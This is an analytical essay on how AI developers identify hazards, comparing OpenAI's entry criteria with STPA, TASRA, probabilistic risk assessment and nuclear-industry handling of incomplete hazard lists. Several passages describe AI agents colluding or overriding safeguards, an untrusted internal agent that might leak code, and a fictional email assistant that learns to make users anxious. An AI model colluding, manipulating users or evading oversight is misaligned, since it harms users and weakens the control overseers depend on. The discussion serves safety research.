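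Developers can reply that a threshold is only an opinion if no test can show whether it has been crossed. A company that stopped a release because of an untestable suspicion could not tell when it was safe to resume. This is a good reason not to set a threshold for such a hazard, but a poor reason to leave it off every list, since readers may assume that an unlisted hazard is not a danger. Ziosi and colleagues caution readers about this in their survey of AI risk management. They say that areas where they identified few open problems are too little explored for anyone to state the problems clearly, rather than more advanced or less important.

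### Old harms on a larger scale

Most of the social harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as government spying and hiring discrimination, are older than frontier AI. OpenAI's "net new" criterion can include an old harm at a new scale or cost, but an assessor has to decide how large the change must be. A harm that grows by 10 per cent a year roughly doubles in seven years, with no obvious year in which it became new. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 helps assessors notice this kind of gradual growth.

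Old harms can also grow because AI removes something that held them back. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. Such an industry still needs employees, and some people refuse to work for it. Those refusals would matter much less if it could easily find competent AI workers. The harm would not be new, so an assessor looking for new kinds of harm might not list it.

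Researchers are divided along similar lines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The safety papers focused mainly on anticipating risks from AI capabilities, while the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. That figure probably exaggerates the hostility, because many technical papers have no reason to mention the other field, and a language model did the scoring. Even so, a company that recruits its assessors from safety research will probably hear fewer proposals about discrimination or surveillance.

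The "net new" criterion makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding the model does not prevent a harm that people can cause just as easily without it. The criterion is less suited to deciding which harms to monitor.

### Small harms with a large sum

Kasirzadeh explains that some people define risk as probability multiplied by cost, using the example of an AI system that gives medical advice. If the advice is wrong in 1 per cent of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The figures are only illustrative, but with 40 million consultations a year the expected cost would be $200 billion. That total is on the scale of OpenAI's severity threshold, but it comes from 400,000 separate mistakes, none of which is anywhere near the threshold.

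OpenAI's figure could in principle apply to a yearly total, but an assessor who has to describe a plausible disaster will more easily think of one terrible event than of 400,000 ordinary ones. Even if the total counted as severe, the hazard would probably fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because the developer could correct the system after the first few claims.

That possibility is also the best reply to the objection. Frequent small harms produce data, and courts, insurers and regulators have experience with them. A developer doesn't need to anticipate medical errors the way it needs to anticipate an engineered pandemic.

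The reply is weaker when no individual victim can make a claim. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) distinguishes "sexy" catastrophic risks, such as asteroid strikes, from "unsexy" ones, such as climate change. Nathaniel Cooke, summarizing her argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that unsexy risks often involve gradual damage to things everyone shares, and that people slowly change their idea of what is normal. If trust in news declines a little each year, nobody files a claim, and after ten years many readers may not remember it being higher.

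### Harm from deployment and from several systems

OpenAI tracks capabilities, so a harm that depends on how people use a system, or on what other systems do, is hard to add to its list. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, make a similar criticism of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, such as the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for adding a "structural" perspective, which considers how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the way people build and use it.

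A clear example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. A test of the car's ability to detect people might have found nothing wrong.

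Technology can also contribute to harm when it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the theory that railways helped to cause the First World War, because Europe's interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate this. The AI equivalent would be a system that tracks missiles and submarines so well that nuclear states fear losing their ability to retaliate. In a crisis, a state with purely defensive aims might then feel pressure to strike first. AI would have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen".

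Incentives are hard to list as a separate hazard because they contribute to so many others. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a product of competition. Adding a question about incentives under each heading might therefore improve a list of capabilities more than adding a separate heading called "structural risk".

Harm from several interacting systems is easier to define. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

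- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people don't want them to, such as in a market where they should compete.

Making each agent obey its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want different things. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound as other agents act on them. A group might also develop dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, so each member, tested separately, could stay below OpenAI's thresholds while the group exceeded them.

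Developers don't control other companies' agents and can't test every combination, since twenty widely used agents would form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But they can test how large numbers of copies of their own model behave together without anyone else's permission. These tests are relevant because developers can run millions of copies of a trained system, so many of the agents in a group may be copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues recommend tests of this sort, including tests for manipulation, collusion and the overriding of safeguards. Some multi-agent hazards could therefore become measurable enough for a short list.

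### The effect of requiring all five criteria

Even if every criterion is sensible, requiring all five makes omissions much more likely. Suppose that a hazard truly meets all five, and that assessors judge each criterion correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the hazard gets onto the list is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

If assessors judged each criterion correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would wrongly exclude about four in ten of the hazards that belong on the list. To exclude only one in ten, they would need to judge each criterion correctly about 98 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent accuracy rate is an assumption, but some error is likely, given that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite conclusions about persuasion and manipulation.

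The errors are unlikely to be independent. The hazard would pass 90 per cent of the time if they always occurred together, so that assessors who misjudged one criterion also misjudged the other four, but only 50 per cent of the time if no two errors ever occurred together. Errors that tend to coincide therefore raise the number of hazards admitted.

The remaining omissions may all be of the same kind. Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. In Cooke's summary, sexy risks fit neatly into an existing discipline, begin suddenly and involve advanced technology, while unsexy risks cross disciplines, build up gradually and come mainly from human behaviour. These traits affect how a risk fares on OpenAI's criteria. A risk that fits one discipline is easier to measure and explain, a sudden one counts as instantaneous, and one that involves advanced technology more easily looks new. A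 hazard that seems weak on one criterion for these reasons will probably seem weak on others.

Suppose 100 hazards deserve entry, 80 of them sudden and technical and 20 slow and diffuse. Assessors judge the slow ones much less accurately, but their accuracy on each criterion still averages 90 per cent across all 100.

| | Sudden and technical | Slow and diffuse | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that deserve entry | 80 | 20 | 100 |
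| Chance of judging each criterion correctly | 97.5% | 60% | 90% on average |
| Chance of passing all five | 88% | 8% | 72% |
| Hazards admitted | About 70 | About 2 | About 72 |

The list contains 72 hazards, compared with 59 if the errors were independent, but it includes only about two of the 20 slow hazards. An auditor who checked only the total would see an improvement and could miss the loss of almost an entire class.

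A second review helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum would judge new risks by the same four features as existing ones. If reviewers judged each feature correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a deserving hazard would pass all four 66 per cent of the time. An independent second review of the rejected hazards would raise this to 88 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who apply the same features to the same kind of hazard will probably repeat many of the original errors.

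Developers could instead admit any hazard that seems to meet at least four of the five criteria. If errors are independent, a hazard that truly meets all five would pass 92 per cent of the time, but one that truly meets only four would pass 69 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. OpenAI would count most of the extra entries as mistakes. A critic might welcome some of them, because a slow harm that fails only the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion is the kind of hazard Kasirzadeh worries about.

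### Whether a longer list would help

If the criteria are too loose, a list no longer shows which risks matter most, so the critics also need a way to choose among risks. Kasirzadeh limits her argument to "critically significant" social risks but leaves how to set critical thresholds to later work. Hammond and colleagues give more than 30 instances of multi-agent risk, far too many for a developer to track separately.

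Critics also have to explain how the harm would happen, but so do developers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that people mostly describe even the best-known catastrophic AI risks in vague terms, and sets out to map step-by-step pathways for six. Developers usually test for three of these (CBRN, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control). The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. A missing pathway may therefore mean only that nobody has mapped one yet. Mapping a pathway doesn't show that a harm is likely, but OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires only that it be possible to identify one.

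The strongest reason to keep some of these harms off a developer's list is that withholding a model would do little to prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI, so a company that held back one model might lose customers to a rival. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, but they propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control over institutions, and finding ways to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. A single company could not carry out most of these measures.

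Kasirzadeh accepts that different harms need different remedies, so she recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent decisive catastrophes, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data to catch accumulative ones. She draws on how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. This would let developers keep a short list of reasons to withhold a model while other organisations kept longer lists of harms to monitor. But somebody would have to connect the lists, because Kasirzadeh warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed.

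Zwetsloot and Dafoe also favour collective norms and institutions, because many structural risks are beyond the reach of any one company or country. They take some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, because it shows that governments can sometimes cooperate against a harm that nobody intends. But such agreements, they note, require enough agreement on what the problem is, and researchers still disagree about how gradual disempowerment would unfold.

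## The case for deriving hazards from the structure of the system

Developers and their critics disagree about which hazards should pass the entry criteria, but both consider only hazards that somebody has proposed. Some safety engineers would instead build a model of the system, including its people, rules and software, and ask how each part could contribute to harm. This method should find some hazards that no expert thought of and no document mentions.

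Some researchers have tried to compile all the harms that AI models could cause. Khlaaf objects that these compilations don't show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, or how a developer would find it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool could read a hundred entries without learning which harms to expect when it uses the tool.

### STPA in four steps

The best-known structural method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something failed to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a working part that follows a bad instruction. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a crew that flies a working aircraft into the ground. An analyst who looks only for technical failures may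 leave that accident out.

In STPA, the analyst starts by listing losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, leaked secrets or a failed mission. The analyst then draws a boundary around the system and names its hazards. A hazard here is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it, which is a narrower meaning than most engineers give the word. A release of radioactive material from a plant is a hazard in this sense, but the wind that carries the material towards a city isn't, because the plant's designers can't control the wind.

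Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to name no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Some developers' lists are as short for other reasons, but Leveson and Thomas want broad conditions that a reviewer can take in at once, so that a missing one is easier to notice. They leave the detail to later steps.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom. In aviation, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, and the crew commands the aircraft's automation. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. An arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, which may not be obeyed. Each controller also has a "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. These can be wrong, as when a driver thinks the car is in park but it is in reverse. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that receives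 no feedback about the process it commands.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command, or "control action", and asks when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities: the controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a potentially safe one too early or too late, or applies it for too long or stops it too soon. In the last step, the analyst writes causal scenarios that explain why the unsafe action might happen. These scenarios also cover correct commands that are not carried out.

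### One release decision, worked through

Suppose a developer has a release board that must approve each model before customers can use it. The loss is death or injury to members of the public. The hazard is that customers have access to a model that will give them working help with a biological weapon. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint that customers must not have access to such a model. In the control structure, the board sits above the product team and gives it one command, approval. Evaluators send the board their test results.

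| How the approval can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The board does not give it | The board holds back a corrected version while customers keep using one whose safeguards they can bypass |
| The board gives it when it should not | The board approves a model whose safeguards failed in testing |
| The board gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The board approves a model before the evaluators have tested the final version |
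| The approval lasts for the wrong length of time | The approval still stands after somebody publishes a way around the safeguards |

An analyst working from a list of dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to notice the danger in the top row, because withholding approval looks cautious. The bottom row makes sense only if the analyst treats approval as a permission that lasts until the board withdraws it.

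The analyst now asks why an approval might stand for too long. The staff who monitor misuse may report to the product team instead of the board, so the board still believes that the safeguards work. The board may know about the problem but delay because a large customer depends on the model and no rule sets a deadline. Or the board may withdraw its approval promptly, but copies on customers' own computers may keep running. The remedies are, respectively, a new reporting line, a deadline, and a way to disable copies.

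All of this could happen even if the model has gained no new abilities since its release. OpenAI's Tracked Category for biology covers the capability that makes the outcome so dangerous, but no test of the model would reveal the missing report to the board, because that is a fact about the company.

The method produces many questions. A control structure with 25 control actions gives 100 combinations to consider, and each can have several answers, but the analyst can at least see which combinations nobody has considered.

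### What Mylius found with STPA

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how frontier AI companies identify hazards. Their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no description of a systematic method. He then applied STPA to an AI agent that a company uses for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent might leak the company's secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this situation.

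Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards and followed one of each through the analysis. Most commands had several unsafe forms. He chose four unsafe actions and looked for their causes, which ranged from a software bug in a safeguard to conflicting priorities among the staff. For example, staff authorized to shut the agent down might delay because a shutdown would interrupt valuable research. A capability list would leave out this hazard because it comes from the incentives of the people who supervise the agent.

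He concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. The caution is appropriate because he worked from a published description, not a company's real system, and he only proposes a pilot study to make the direct comparison. In the pilot, one or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their results with the hazards the company's current methods had found, and record the cost.

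A pilot of STPA at Google suggests that the method could require only modest effort. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in Google's services, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is Google's own and concerns service reliability, so the pilot is better evidence that software companies can use STPA than of what STPA would find in frontier AI.

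### Working down from the outcome

Nuclear analysts use a related method, the master logic diagram, to derive initiating events. The analyst writes an unwanted outcome at the top, asks what could cause it, and divides each answer into narrower ones until the branches reach events that can start an accident. The diagram looks like a fault tree, but analysts use it to find entries for the list. They then group events that require the same plant response and draw an event tree for each group.

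For example, the fuel in a reactor core overheats only if it produces more heat than the coolant carries away, so either heat production rises or heat removal falls. Heat removal falls if coolant leaks out, stops circulating, or cannot pass its heat on. By asking what could cause each of these, an analyst would identify a burst pipe, a failed pump, and a loss of water to the steam generators, even without having heard of a coolant pump failing.

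The division works well because it rests on the conservation of energy. Every cause of overheating must involve either heat production or heat removal, and engineers know how to examine both. But the diagram covers only the causes of the outcome at the top. During refuelling, a crane could drop a bundle of fuel rods and crack it without overheating anything, and an analyst who started from "the fuel overheats" would miss that accident.

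AI has no such law for dividing its harms. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) divide them by accountability instead, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They compare their decision tree to a fault tree. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the endpoints cover every case. The tree starts from society-scale harm caused by AI technology, and five yes-or-no questions then lead to six types of risk.

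| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
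| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real precedent for Type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, although people reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine a "production web", in which competition pushes companies to automate until they mostly trade with one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues later called a similar process gradual disempowerment.

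The stories for the next two types are fictional, but they show what an ordinary product test could miss. In a Type 2 story, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months and users like it. The chatbot then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties, and groups of friends receive the same advice to get away from whatever is causing them stress. Many leave their jobs or colleges together. The company had tested the chatbot only on individuals.

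In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns from how often people send the replies it suggests. People send more of these replies when the assistant makes them anxious about offending somebody, so it learns to make them anxious. Years pass before everyone notices that people have become less trusting. The company expected a large effect on society but misjudged whether it would be good.

Type 4 covers cases where a company anticipates the harm and carries on. In the example, a company learns from automated experiments that it gains users when its existing users create problems for one another that only its products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Types 5 and 6 cover deliberate harm, such as criminals using AI for terrorism and states using it in war or law enforcement.

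The tree's main addition is Type 1, harm from many systems whose creators had different aims. An earlier taxonomy of dangerous AI, by Roman Yampolskiy, sorted risks partly by what a system's creators intended. Critch and Russell point out that this leaves out Type 1 harm, which has no single intention behind it to classify. They found the gap by asking whether the categories covered every case, which is a reason to attempt an exhaustive division even if it doesn't fully succeed.

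### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, go beyond classification and adapt the nuclear method as a whole. They criticise companies' safety frameworks for concentrating on misuse and a few technical capabilities while overlooking interactions between capabilities, between AI systems, and between AI and society. Their alternative divides the subject into four categories of "aspect":

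- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, the inputs, tools and surroundings that let a system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of life where harm occurs, such as public institutions

Each category branches through groups, aspects and clusters down to individual hazards. The assessor works through the branches with three kinds of analysis.

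In bottleneck analysis, an assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holds every other aspect fixed, and looks for new harms that become possible. The chosen aspect can be a feature of society. For example, the assessor might leave the model unchanged and suppose that people's shared means of telling true from false have become much weaker, so that the same model could do more damage. Developers who list only capabilities never vary features of society, although Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario depends on them.

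Competence-incompetence analysis divides harms into those caused by a system succeeding at something people don't want and those caused by a system failing at something they do want. The two can combine. A system that is good at planning but bad at foreseeing side effects may competently carry out an unsafe plan. A test of planning ability would not detect its weakness at foreseeing side effects.

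Aspect interaction analysis looks for harm that needs two aspects together. The number of groups of three or more grows as quickly as the number of combinations of failed parts. For these groups, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors use a catalogue of threats that people already know or can imagine, which means the structural method goes back to relying on a collected list.

The assessor then traces a path between an aspect of the system and a harm in the world, working from both ends. A set of "propagation operators" describes how harm spreads or grows. For example, small biases in an AI system's medical diagnoses add up as more patients use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models and disadvantage the same group of people, and doctors adapt their habits to the technology. Because no single step has to look severe, this tool suits accumulative harm much better than an event tree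 does.

To estimate likelihood, the assessor multiplies the probabilities along the path, as in an event tree: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody then misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Assessors would seldom have precise figures, so Wisakanto and colleagues use nine broad bands of likelihood and six levels of severity. Each combination corresponds to a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects, which stops minor scenarios from diluting a serious one. It also means that a group with a hundred scenarios at level 6 gets the same score as a group with one. A careful reader would need to check a separate table for the number of scenarios at each severity and likelihood.

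There is still little evidence for the method. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing. Expert reviewers particularly valued how it breaks scenarios into steps and traces them in both directions. They also thought it showed promise for finding combinations of seemingly harmless capabilities that could get past ordinary controls. This feedback supports the questions used in the method, but it doesn't show how many hazards the method finds that other lists had missed.

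### Whether an exhaustive division finds every hazard

Any division into "A" and "not A" covers everything, whether or not it is useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster would fit into one of the two groups, but knowing which one would not help anyone prevent it.

Even a sensible division of hazards guarantees only that each harm has a place in the list, not that anyone will think of it. Suppose a developer divides its hazards into "cyberattacks" and "everything else". The list is complete, but the developer has learned nothing by making it. The security team can plan tests for cyberattacks, but nobody can plan tests for a category defined only by what it excludes.

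Type 1 began as this sort of remainder. Critch and Russell call it a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything. They made it useful by describing what might be in it, such as automated companies that trade in a closed loop, and by proposing something to watch, such as how algorithms from many companies interact worldwide. The tree's logic left a gap to fill, but they had to imagine what could fill it, including the closed loop.

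Like HAZOP's guide words, STPA's four kinds of unsafe action seem to cover every possibility, but they are general. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. For example, "the board approves a model when it should not" covers every dangerous model anyone could build. The analyst still has to think of the particular circumstances, much as a HAZOP team has to decide what "other than" might mean for a pipe.

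A division can also obscure a hazard that it covers. All five of TASRA's questions concern the AI's creators. If a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to plan an attack, the answers depend on what the company expected, so an assessor who applies the questions literally will file the attack under Type 3 ("worse than expected") or Type 4 ("willful indifference"). The attack falls under Type 5 only if the assessor counts the terrorist as a creator. The answers may also be unclear. In a company of several thousand people, some of the safety staff may foresee a harm that the executives sincerely doubt, and the harm then fits both Type 3 and Type 4.

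The system boundary causes a larger problem. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and they recommend including the parts that its designers can control to some extent. This is practical for an aircraft, but for an AI developer it tends to exclude competitors, voters and the labour market, where the causes of gradual disempowerment lie. An analyst could find every unsafe action within the company and still miss a harm that arises because many companies each do something reasonable.

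Mylius's demonstration shows how much the results of a hazard analysis depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. He defined the system as the AI company, left the internet outside it, and considered only the period after deployment. The six losses he lists all fall on the company, such as stolen intellectual property, fines and damage to its reputation. He knew the list was partial, and notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders and losses such as harm to national security. But a company that copied his table without the note would have a systematic analysis that left out injuries to the public. Wisakanto and colleagues see the same danger in safety cases, which can exclude risks by definition, just as a narrow operational design domain can.

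Even within the boundary, a control structure does not usually capture physical proximity or the spread of fire, as Leveson and Thomas note. A fire in one machine can spread to another in the same room even if the diagram has no arrow between them. Similarly, two companies may build AI products on the same underlying model. Neither company controls the other, but a flaw in the model could make both products fail on the same day.

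With structural methods, the completeness of the hazard list therefore depends on the completeness of the model. A single omission can then leave a larger gap. A team that forgets one entry on an ordinary list misses one hazard, while an STPA team that leaves out a controller with five control actions misses 20 combinations, all concerning the same person or program.

### The proponents' answer

Supporters of these methods reply that a model is much easier to check than a list. An outsider who reads a list of three hazards has no obvious way to tell whether a fourth is missing. With a control structure, the outsider can ask who can withdraw an approval, who tells them that something has gone wrong, and whether those people are in the diagram. Employees can answer these questions without being experts on catastrophe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) extends this to the last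 step of the method by proposing a formal structure for causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can judge whether the set is complete and find any gaps.

Leveson and Thomas also don't expect the first model to be right. They let an analyst start with a single controller, one control action and one controlled process, because the analysis will expose missing commands and feedback. In the release example, asking why an approval might last too long revealed that the monitoring staff did not report to the board. The analyst can add that reporting line to the diagram and repeat the questions, and can also revise the list of hazards if a later step uncovers a new one.

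Mylius suggests that an analysis could also widen the system's boundary to include a company's senior leaders, regulators and the firms that supply its computing power. He notes that investigators have used STPA's sister method, which explains accidents after they happen, on the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. A control structure can evidently represent whole institutions. The investigators had an easier task, though, because they already knew which institutions had mattered.

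Wisakanto and colleagues, who apply these methods to AI, write that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they describe their approach as systematic sampling. They accept a shallower analysis of each hazard in return for wider coverage, since an excellent analysis can be less useful than a rough one if it addresses the wrong question. Their assessors still choose which paths to analyse, partly by how severe the harm seems and partly by how prominent the threat is in the literature. This choice could exclude slow and unfamiliar harms for the same reasons that they fail OpenAI's criteria.

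Mylius's approach lets developers keep their short lists. If a company has already identified a hazard that could do enormous damage, he thinks it should concentrate on preventing that hazard before aiming for full coverage. STPA would help it find ways its safeguards and staff could fail, and check whether an existing safety case had missed any. Koessler and Schuett give STPA a similar role. They class it as a technique for analysing risks rather than identifying them, and they "encourage" its use but "strongly recommend" taxonomies.

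Their classification fits Mylius's demonstration, where the 18 hazards came from a threat model that he assumed already existed. He used STPA to derive the unsafe actions and their causes, but not the hazards. STPA does not derive the losses either. Leveson and Thomas leave that choice to the stakeholders, and mention management, regulators and customers as possible sources. If no stakeholder names the public's loss of influence over its government as a loss, the finished analysis will not link any unsafe control action to it.

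## The case for treating every hazard list as incomplete

A team that forgets to name a loss can't make up for it by analysing the other losses more carefully. Some risk analysts conclude that no method will eliminate omissions, and that developers and regulators should decide in advance how to allow for them. Nuclear engineers have turned this idea into a written procedure.

### How the NRC sorts uncertainty

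*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855, Revision 1; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how plant operators should handle uncertainty when they use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to justify a change at a plant.

It separates randomness from lack of knowledge. Randomness means nobody can predict which attempt to start a pump will fail, so a PRA represents such failures with probabilities. Lack of knowledge can concern the analysis's parameters, models or completeness.

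| Uncertainty | What the analysts don't know | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The right value for a number | How often a very large earthquake occurs | Give each possible value a probability and carry the whole range through the calculation |
| Model | Which of several approaches fits the plant best | How the seals of a coolant pump behave when they lose cooling | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions, or use an approach that experts widely accept |
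| Completeness, known omission | How much risk comes from something they left out | Accidents while the reactor is shut down | Add it, change the proposal so that it doesn't matter, or show that its contribution is small |
| Completeness, unknown omission | What else could go wrong | A form of damage that nobody has recognised | Defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring |

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest to calculate, but analysts can still get it wrong. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail. Analysts think valves of this type fail either 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent of the time, with equal probability, so the average is 1 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 10,000 for a double failure. But the same rate applies to both valves, so the analysts should square each possible rate before averaging, which gives 1.81 in 10,000. Drouin and colleagues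 call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and expect operators to check whether it affects their results.

NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) illustrates model uncertainty with two computer programs that predict how a reactor core melts. They make different assumptions, for example about how far solid debris blocks the flow of coolant, yet both fit the limited data well. An analyst can run both and see whether the decision changes. But neither a wider range of numbers nor a second program will reveal an initiating event that is missing from the analysis.

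### Omissions that analysts know about

An operator may have no earthquake model, or may skip a failure because it seems too minor to justify the work. Engineers have not agreed on a method for some problems, such as how a plant's organisation affects its safety. In these cases, the analysts can at least name what they left out.

An operator without a model of shutdown accidents can build one, or narrow its proposal so that the change doesn't affect any equipment needed during shutdown. Otherwise it has to show that omitting these accidents can't affect the decision. An operator can justify some omissions without calculation, such as leaving out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert.

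Where the answer is less obvious, the operator can use a bounding analysis, which calculates an upper limit for the risk instead of a best estimate. For fires in one room, the analysts could assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that the fire suppression system does nothing. If the risk is negligible by the NRC's numerical criteria even then, the analysts don't need to model the room in detail. If it isn't, they can replace the worst assumptions with less pessimistic ones, and then with realistic ones.

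A bounding analysis saves work without hiding the omission, but it covers only the worst "credible" outcome. Drouin and colleagues call an outcome credible if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis. The fire analysis would not cover smoke that spreads through a duct into the control room unless somebody had thought of the duct. Pessimistic estimates can also distort priorities. If analysts greatly exaggerate the risk of fire, the other hazards look less important than they are.

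AI developers could use the same technique for hazards they can't measure. A company could assume that its model is as persuasive as the best human campaigner and that every safeguard fails, and then estimate the harm. If the harm stayed below the company's severity threshold, the company could justify leaving persuasion off the list in a way that outsiders could check. If not, it would at least know that the omission mattered.

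### Omissions that nobody has recognised

Drouin and colleagues accept that no calculation can deal with a failure mechanism that nobody knows about. For these they rely on three of the NRC's general principles:

- Defence in depth: the plant has several layers of protection, so an unforeseen failure of one layer need not cause an accident.
- Safety margins: engineers keep equipment well within its limits. For instance, they treat a battery as depleted once it passes a deliberately cautious limit, even though it probably has some charge left.
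- Monitoring: after a change, the operator tracks performance so that it notices any deterioration early, including effects that nobody predicted.

None of these requires anyone to name the hazard. A reserve parachute helps whether the main one fails because of bad packing or a defect no skydiver has seen before, unless the same defect affects both.

The NRC's course illustrates completeness uncertainty with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where concentrated boric acid had severely corroded the head of the reactor vessel. According to the course, engineers at some plants had already found acid leaks but greatly underestimated the corrosion because they were wrong about the type of leak or the conditions around it. Engineers can therefore know about a hazard in general and still miss the form it takes in their own plant. Monitoring may not help in such cases, because engineers who expect slow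 corrosion will probably inspect too rarely.

Under the NRC's review process, an overlooked hazard can also reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed it, because it makes the estimated risk too low. NRC staff check the scope of every PRA, but how much justification they demand depends mostly on how close the estimated risk comes to the acceptance guideline. If the estimate is about a tenth of the guideline or less, they generally don't audit the PRA. In the worked event tree, one missing initiating event made the true accident rate eleven times the estimate, which would have used up a tenfold margin.

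Asking experts what they are unsure about doesn't ensure that a hazard list is complete. NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) collected 133 sources of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments and described 78 of them in detail. Only six of the 78 appear under completeness. That small number is poor evidence that omissions are rare, because participants could name only the omissions they already knew about.

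### What the Lewis review found

Doubts about completeness are almost as old as reactor PRA. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability and consequences of accidents at US nuclear plants. Congressman Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC appointed a review group led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California.

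Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event trees and fault trees. Instead, they said analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. Even then, the result remains open to revision.

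The study did not meet this standard. It had dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible, and the reviewers were not convinced. But they could not say whether its estimate of the risk was too high or too low, because incomplete trees and a weak treatment of failures with a common cause lowered it, while cautious assumptions and giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency raised it. The reviewers were sure only that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed.

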